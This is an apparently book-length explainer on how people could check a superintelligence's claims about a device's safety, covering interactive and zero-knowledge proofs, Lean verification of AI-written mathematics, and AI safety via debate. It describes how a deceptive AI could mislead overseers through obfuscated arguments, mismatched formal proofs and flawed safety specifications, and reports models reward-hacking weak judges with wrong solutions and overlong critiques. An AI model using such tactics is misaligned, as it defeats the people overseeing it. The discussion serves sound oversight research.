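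Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave a well-known example that can be described with wiring diagrams. Suppose the engineers have two diagrams with 100 numbered junctions each, and the superintelligence claims that no renumbering would turn one into the other. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ renumberings, too many to try. Instead, an engineer secretly picks one diagram by tossing a coin, shuffles its numbers and asks the superintelligence which diagram it came from. If the diagrams differ as claimed, the superintelligence can always tell. If they don't, the shuffled copy contains no clue, and even a superintelligence can only guess. If the engineer repeats the test twenty times, the chance of it guessing right every time is less than one in a million.

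Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a limited checker can verify the answers to a huge range of problems by questioning a prover. Under his theorem, IP = PSPACE, the problems that can be checked this way (IP) are exactly those that a computer could solve with limited memory but unlimited time (PSPACE). For example, a game that lasts 100 moves, with 30 choices at each, has about 10¹⁴⁸ lines of play. A computer could search them all while remembering only the current line, though it would never finish in practice. By questioning a prover with unlimited computing power, a checker could find out who wins without doing the search.

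Shamir built on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Suppose a device has two switches, x and y, each set to 0 (off) or 1 (on), and is dangerous if either is on. The formula f(x, y) = x + y − xy gives 1 for a dangerous setting and 0 for a safe one, so its values over the four settings add up to 3. A lying prover claims the total is 2.

1. The checker asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true answer is x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which would expose the lie. The prover therefore sends a false formula whose values add up to 2, such as the constant 1.
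2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 7. The false formula gives 1, so the prover must now defend the claim that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 1, although the true sum is 8.
3. The checker asks for f(7, y) as a formula in y. The true answer is 7 − 6y. The prover sends 7 − 13y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 as required.
4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 4. The prover's formula gives −45. She works out f(7, 4) = 7 + 4 − 28 = −17 for herself and catches the lie.

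Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a lie goes undetected in a round only if the checker's random number is the crossing point. A device with thirty switches has over a billion settings, but the checker needs only thirty rounds. If every formula describes a straight line and she picks each number from a million possibilities, a liar has at most a 30 in a million chance of fooling her, even if it is far more intelligent than the engineers.

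Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also introduced zero-knowledge proofs, in which the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. Later researchers showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, anyone who has a proof of a theorem can convince others that they have it without revealing any of it. A superintelligence worried about information hazards could use this method to prove a formal claim about the device without revealing why it is true.

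### Mathematics written by machines

Mathematicians have less need for random questions because they can write a proof out in full. Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small part of it, called the kernel, checks every step.

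Formal proofs used to be very slow to write. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a 2005 estimate of about a working week per textbook page, so a 120-page paper would have taken more than two years. AI systems now produce formal proofs alongside their papers.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, nearly all written by a model it had not released. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours each of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).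 Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts have a Lean proof. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. But he thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worries about the majority that Lean has not checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

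Understanding the papers has been harder. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague could make so little sense of the paper that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, did better with an earlier machine proof. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, reports that Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting it. OpenAI published its own version four hours before theirs, but Kogler considers theirs much better.

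Some mathematicians have begun to use results they can't follow. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, according to Mosregtoday's *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*. He said nobody had yet verified the proof and that he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

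Other claims have even less public evidence. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. But the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports, so everyone else has only the company's claim.

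### A certificate for a different proof

In September OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in a finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they did not match.

They first show how this can happen with a much easier claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. The chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the faulty argument was sound.

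The Navier–Stokes mismatches are subtler. At one point the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. At another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The system that writes the Lean code succeeds when Lean accepts a proof of the right theorem, whether or not that proof follows the paper.

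Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and people can still compare two particular proofs. Bastounis and colleagues did so themselves, though they found it slow and delicate.

The same thing could happen to the engineers if the superintelligence gave them thirty readable steps and a certificate for the conclusion. The certificate could be valid even if several of the steps were wrong. The errors would do no harm while the engineers only obeyed. But the certificate would probably make them trust the steps more, and they might then apply a wrong step to the low-power redesign.

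### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports him saying that a printed proof would be far too long for any human to check. At ten seconds a line, reading the code would take about 24 years of full-time work. One checking program, con-leche, accepted the code in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

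A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several checking programs, written in different languages, then accepted the proof. A bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

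Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the volunteers also checked an inert copy of the files, so that malicious code in the originals could not interfere. This precaution would matter more with a machine they distrusted.

Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all the arguments in his proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, and he has been writing a readable account with the help of three AI systems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a draft that grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

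### Simon says

Philosophers have argued about such proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases and proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof from beginning to end. To accept this one, they had to believe that a machine had run correctly, which is an empirical matter, like trusting the result of an experiment.

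Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then starts to write that he has checked some proofs that are too long to include. His record is so good that the other Martians accept "Simon says" as a justification. The engineers would be in the same position if the superintelligence gave them only its verdict.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way of checking a proof, not part of what makes it a proof, so the computer had changed only how proofs are checked. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians had long relied on empirical facts, such as the reliability of the person doing a calculation. Both replies seem right, and a Lean proof also gives people much more than Simon's word. Anyone can run it through a checker written by somebody else, and the checker is small enough for specialists to understand.

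But most people will not do this. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not think he knows them until he has studied the proofs and convinced himself.

John Hardwig would have set a lower standard for accepting a proof. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) he discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have justified the whole result alone. If knowledge required each person to have all the evidence, nobody would know what the paper had shown. He concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

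A common reply is that people who rely on experts still need evidence that the experts are reliable. There is good evidence of this kind for Lean's checkers. But somebody presumably understood each part of Hardwig's physics experiment, so a reader with a question could have found a person to answer it. There may be nobody yet who can answer questions about some parts of Alpöge's proof, and the checkers can confirm that a step is valid but not show what it is for.

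William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, thought this kind of explanation was the point of mathematics. In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), he wrote that the quarrel over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth and arose because people wanted to understand why it was true. He also recalled that after he proved a series of major results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, other mathematicians left the field. Many of them thought he was finishing the subject, and his papers did little to teach them his way of thinking. In a later project he put much more effort into helping others understand, and that field grew.

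Certificates could have the same effect as Thurston's early papers. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem on a conference slide and never writing up the proof. He thinks that by claiming the theorem he removed anyone else's reason to write it up. Fields medallist Terence Tao compares a known solution to a film spoiler, because people can't explore a problem as richly once they know that somebody has solved it.

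On the other hand, people can study a complete proof of a result they know is true. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects researchers to divide huge proofs into parts and understand each one, according to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. In the same article, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguishes proofs that are incomprehensible because nobody has explained them well from proofs that are too complex to read in a lifetime. Rubinstein's rapid progress suggests that at least part of Alpöge's proof is of the first kind, but it is too early to know about the rest.

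People also need to understand a result to change it. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) draws on his doctoral work in the 1980s, when he recorded programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software. A program can run correctly and still confuse the person who has to change it, and a proof that passes Lean's check may be just as hard to adapt. The engineers' low-power redesign is this kind of change.

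### Why "this device is safe" is not yet a theorem

The checkers could establish that Alpöge had proved a formal statement, but human experts had to judge that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis. This was about as easy as such judgements get, because the statement is short and mathematicians have known for 167 years what it means. Other cases can be difficult, even within mathematics. According to a paper discussed in the Lean community's chat archive (2026), many open problems are easy to misread, so an expert still has to decide whether a verified proof answers the intended question.

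Turning "this device is safe" into a theorem would take much more work. It might end up as:

for every starting state in S, every sequence of actions in U and every time t up to T, the state x(t) is not in B

Someone has to decide what each part includes. S might include a hospital basement or only a laboratory. U might cover an owner who removes the casing. T could be a year or a century, and B, the set of bad outcomes, might contain burns but not mass unemployment. They also have to choose a model of the world that determines x(t), the state of the device and its surroundings at each moment. Lean would accept a valid proof whatever they chose.

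Suppose people can safely stand in a field of strength 10, and one device produces at most 6. The superintelligence could correctly prove that the device never exposes anyone to more than 10, at any setting and after any fault. Then a neighbour buys a second device, and together the two fields can reach 12. The proof is still valid, but it assumed that there was only one device.

Something similar has happened with real computers. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a family of attacks that can steal secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to perform certain operations. Proofs that software kept its secrets had usually modelled what the processor computed but not how long it took, so they were still valid but didn't rule out these attacks.

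A model's assumptions can also contradict each other. In ordinary logic, every statement then follows from them, including that the device is safe. The engineers could guard against this by asking the superintelligence for one example of a world that satisfies all the assumptions.

The engineers could also borrow a check that Sutherland used on the Riemann proof. He tested whether the proof led to other statements already known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. The engineers could apply their definition of "safe" to fifty old devices with known records and see whether it classified the ones that had hurt people as unsafe. This would expose many careless definitions, but it would do little about a new kind of harm, particularly one that depends on concepts the engineers don't have.

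David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers should seek guarantees for AI systems by combining a model of the world, a specification of safety and a verifier. Lean, a proof checker, shows how good a verifier can be. The engineers would still have to judge the model and the specification, where a superintelligence with mistaken or hostile aims could most easily mislead them.

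The engineers would have less to check in a proof that the device is dangerous, because one realistic route to disaster is enough to show danger, while safety has to hold in every situation. They could examine that route step by step without judging a model of everything else. But they would then know how to cause the disaster. A zero-knowledge proof would hide the route, but then they couldn't judge whether it was realistic. They could ask a second machine to examine it, but would then have to decide which machine to believe.

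## A lay judge choosing between two expert machines

If a second machine disputes the superintelligence's case against the device, the engineers have to choose between two experts that know far more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to use such disagreements. Two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards one system at the other's expense, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

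"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to think of passports, because each system had a reason to mention whatever the other had left out. Similarly, a beginner at Go can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score after two professionals have played the game out.

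The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting. In their small test, a program identified handwritten digits from six pixels correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When two agents arguing for different digits chose the pixels, it was right 88.9 percent of the time. In theory, debate between perfect players can settle the same wide range of problems as the interactive proofs described earlier.

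### Fourteen judgements instead of 10,000

Suppose a judge reads all 10,000 steps of the argument against the device and has a 99.9 percent chance of assessing each one correctly. If her errors are independent, she has about a 0.005 percent chance of making none.

In a debate, the judge would skip most of the steps. The superintelligence states what its argument has established by step 5,000, and its opponent has to say which half contains an error. They then repeat this with the half the opponent picks, and after fourteen halvings only one step is left. If the judge makes one judgement at each halving, mainly to check that the two halves add up to the whole, her chance of making no mistakes is nearly 99 percent.

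Adding steps only slightly raises the judge's risk of a slip under this method. Many of the steps use concepts no human has, so the superintelligence might have to expand each of those steps into a million simpler ones. That would make about ten billion steps but require only 34 halvings, and the judge would still have about a 97 percent chance of making no slip. Expansion would not help if cognitive closure is real and no number of simpler steps adds up to the missing concept.

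The calculation also assumes that her mistakes are random. If she always misjudged the same ten of the 10,000 steps, her accuracy would still be 99.9 percent. But a dishonest opponent that could predict those ten could steer every dispute to one of them, and a sound argument would then usually lose.

### Errors that neither side can find

Halving an argument to find its error works only if the honest debater knows which half contains the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often prevent this by building a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

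In the simplest example, a quick test proves that a very large number has factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there is no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can only guess which, because being able to tell every time would let her find the factors. If she guesses wrong, the judge examines a true statement and the liar looks honest. The liar can also say that the honest debater's own proof must have a mistake somewhere.

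Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge could learn to distrust this trick, but they found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones. They also describe how to make such arguments. The debater repeatedly picks supporting claims that are each probably true if his answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If his answer is wrong, the chance that ten such claims are all true is only about 1 in 1,000. His argument then almost certainly rests on a false claim, and he doesn't know which one it is either.

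Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Some had about 30 claims before the debaters had written half of the argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a single claim to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano think this happens because experts reason with concepts that laypeople lack. Those concepts keep the expert's argument short, and her trust in them may come from experience, like the mother's judgement of ice. An expert can be right to feel 90 percent sure and still have no argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check.

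This difficulty would be extreme for a superintelligence. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that humans can check may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. An opposing AI might see in its own terms that the case against the device is wrong, but not know which of ten billion human-sized steps is false.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if they could find an error by checking random places when the argument is wrong. If the argument about the device has 10,000 steps and fails only when at least 1,000 of them are wrong, 44 random checks would have a 99 percent chance of finding a wrong step when it fails. If a single wrong step can make the argument fail, people would need 9,900 checks to have the same chance of finding it.

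*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes new rules in response. One system, the prover, still divides its claim into smaller ones. Its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the error and only estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover must then pick one of these claims and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a human can judge.

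Suppose the prover offers ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can identify the false one. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover challenges one of these estimates as too low, it gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Since the claim is true nine times in ten, the prover gains nothing on average from hiding the error.

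Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with not much more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep that prover's average payoff close to zero. An honest prover is also sure to do well under three assumptions, including that it can answer every smaller claim correctly and that the human is right about the small questions at the end.

The third assumption is that the argument is stable, so that small doubts about the smaller claims cause only small doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, for example, the conclusion should have at most a few percent. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. The majority would survive even if 49 of those 200 results were reversed, so a claim about what most studies show is fairly stable. (The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in its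 main theorem. A revision from July 2026 corrects this, and says only that the new rules "mitigate" the problem.)

A chain of argument in which every step is necessary is much less stable. When the prover splits it into two halves, the conclusion can be twice as doubtful as either half, and the reward the theorem guarantees an honest prover halves at every level. After 14 levels, the guaranteed reward is only about one part in 33,000, which would be hard to detect in training. If the superintelligence's argument is such a chain, the new rules may not help much.

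An honest prover that has no stable argument loses, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call erring on the side of safety. Whether this is safe for the engineers depends on what the prover is trying to show. If it claims the device is dangerous and loses, they will think they are free to build it. They would do better to make one side prove that the device is safe, although safety is usually harder to show than danger.

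### Experiments with weaker judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found little benefit when nothing was hidden from the judge. The engineers are closer to the second case, because they could read every step and still not follow the argument.

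Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. One topic was mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

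The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. Those judges' accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could easily be chance, but they became more confident.

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the judges started at 41 percent, so guessing at random would also have raised their accuracy, to about 50 percent. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives the final figure a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it is not clearly better than chance. The judges' confidence was more useful. When Carro and colleagues combined two of their groups, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75 percent of the time, though they made up only about 28 percent of the total.

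Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also found that people judged more accurately after hearing two machines disagree than after hearing one alone, this time with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

Weaker AI systems are less consistent judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles, where one system proposed a solution and another could criticise it. The critic helped in three of the five pairings,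 mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions.

In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked its criticisms. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking after receiving the criticism, treating it as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a person listening to a superintelligence would be much more tempted to stop checking. A single criticism gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

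None of these gaps is comparable to the engineers'. Elasky and colleagues cite Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested four kinds of contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Overseers did best in debate at any given gap, but their success rate fell in all four contests as the other system grew stronger.

Debate may matter more as a training method than for its effect on any single decision. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as its judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose as its accuracy fell. Adding a critic largely prevented this. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when rewards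 were based on an answer key. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems alone, so the gap in ability between judge and model was small here too.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long criticisms. In early runs it wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They admit that the limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle flaw, and the engineers' case could well involve such flaws.

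### Answers written for a weaker reader

Developers can also train a system to write answers that a weaker reader can check, which researchers call legibility training. A common method is a game in which a prover model writes solutions and a weaker verifier model judges whether they are correct. The prover gradually learns to write solutions the verifier can follow. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this training also made solutions easier for people to check when they had little time.

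The training can make the prover less accurate, because its solutions have to be both correct and easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits these jobs between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. The solver's accuracy doesn't change, because its answer is already fixed. The rewritten solutions looked clearer, but the researchers left tests with human readers for later.

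A translator for the superintelligence could save the engineers a lot of work, but it would have the problem Bastounis and colleagues found with the Navier–Stokes proof, where the checked version and the readable version were different arguments. Legibility training could also teach a system which features make a solution look correct to a weak reader. Unless the verifier keeps learning from wrong solutions written to deceive it, the prover can succeed with a proof that only looks correct.

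### Why being convinced may mean little

Suppose the superintelligence argues for 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones, and convinces the engineers of 95 percent of the true claims and 90 percent of the false ones. They then believe 950 true claims and 900 false ones. If they gave a claim a 50 percent chance of being true before hearing the argument, being convinced by it should raise that probability to only 51 percent. If only 10 percent of the false claims had convinced them, the probability should rise to 90 percent.

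A very persuasive speaker's success is therefore less informative, unless it persuades people of true claims much more easily than of false ones. People can learn more from its failures. In the first case, the engineers would find 50 true claims and 100 false ones unconvincing, so if an argument fails to convince them, they should lower their estimate that the claim is true from 50 percent to 33 percent.

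AI systems are already more persuasive than most people can hope to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which nearly 7,000 people held text conversations about British policy or giving to charity. AI systems moved people's opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8, even though they had chosen the topics and had paid time to prepare. In the charity experiment, where each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus, AI raised donations by about 21 pence on average and professional fundraisers by about 7.

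The debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. Go professionals, by contrast, improved after programs like AlphaGo became available.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from speed. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When it had to write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a speaker had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the speaker's claims were wrong.

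These were policy opinions, which people can hold for reasons other than facts, and nobody argued the other side. Debate adds an opponent to make false claims less convincing than true ones. But if both sides can produce claims faster than anyone can check them, the judge may favour whichever side wrote more, as the AI judge did in Kenton and colleagues' early runs.

Explaining something to a listener, rather than just persuading her of it, should leave her able to handle a new case. Carro and colleagues came close to testing this by asking some judges a question their debate had not covered. For example, judges who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might be asked about an accident in 2000. Judges given an uncovered question were right 58.4 percent of the time, about the same as those asked the question they had read about, but not significantly better than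 chance. Even a clear success would have been weak evidence of understanding, because someone who had learned only that supersonic airliners existed could answer both questions.

### A panel ruling on the device

Suppose the engineers let a panel of laypeople decide after hearing the superintelligence argue that the device is dangerous and another machine argue that it isn't. If each member is as accurate as Carro's individual judges, and equally accurate whichever side is right, one member's verdict that the device is dangerous should raise the estimated probability of danger from 50 percent to only about 58 percent.

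Combining the panel members' votes would help somewhat. In Carro and colleagues' data, individual judges in two pooled groups were right 61.3 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 65.3 percent for votes weighted by the judges' confidence. Talking it over afterwards added nothing, and in some panels of identical AI judges, making them agree lowered their accuracy. If panel members made independent errors and were each right 61.3 percent of the time, a majority vote among about 31 of them would be right 90 percent of the time. But they would all have read the same debate, so a misleading argument could fool many of them at once.

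The panel could limit how much each side writes, take as long as it likes over each message, and vote again months later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A verdict that stayed the same after such a delay would depend less on the argument's immediate persuasive effect, though members might also have forgotten good reasons.

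Choosing the opponent is harder. A second copy of the superintelligence would be equally able but would probably have the same blind spots. A machine from another developer might be weaker, but Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a critic can be useful if it spots errors better than the judge does, so it wouldn't need to be as capable as the superintelligence. The panel would probably have to meet in private, since the machines could hardly argue about how the device does harm without revealing how to build it.

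The panel could also learn what the two machines disagree about. If halving reduced the dispute to whether the casing cracks above 400 degrees, an ordinary laboratory could heat a piece of casing and find out. The panel would no longer have to judge which machine sounded more convincing, and the engineers would have a fact they could use in other designs. That fact would be much more valuable than the vote, but getting it depends on reducing the dispute to something people can test.

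Even then, the panel would have heard only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues keep debates short by having the two sides follow a single path through the possible points and replies, and a side that switches to a new argument loses. This is enough to decide whether the original device is dangerous, but not whether a redesign is. Suppose the superintelligence wins by showing that heat cracks the casing at full power. The engineers' low-power redesign never gets that hot, so they might reasonably think it is safe. But the device could have a second danger, unrelated to heat, that never came up because the superintelligence won without it. To find out, the panel would have to hold another debate about the redesign.
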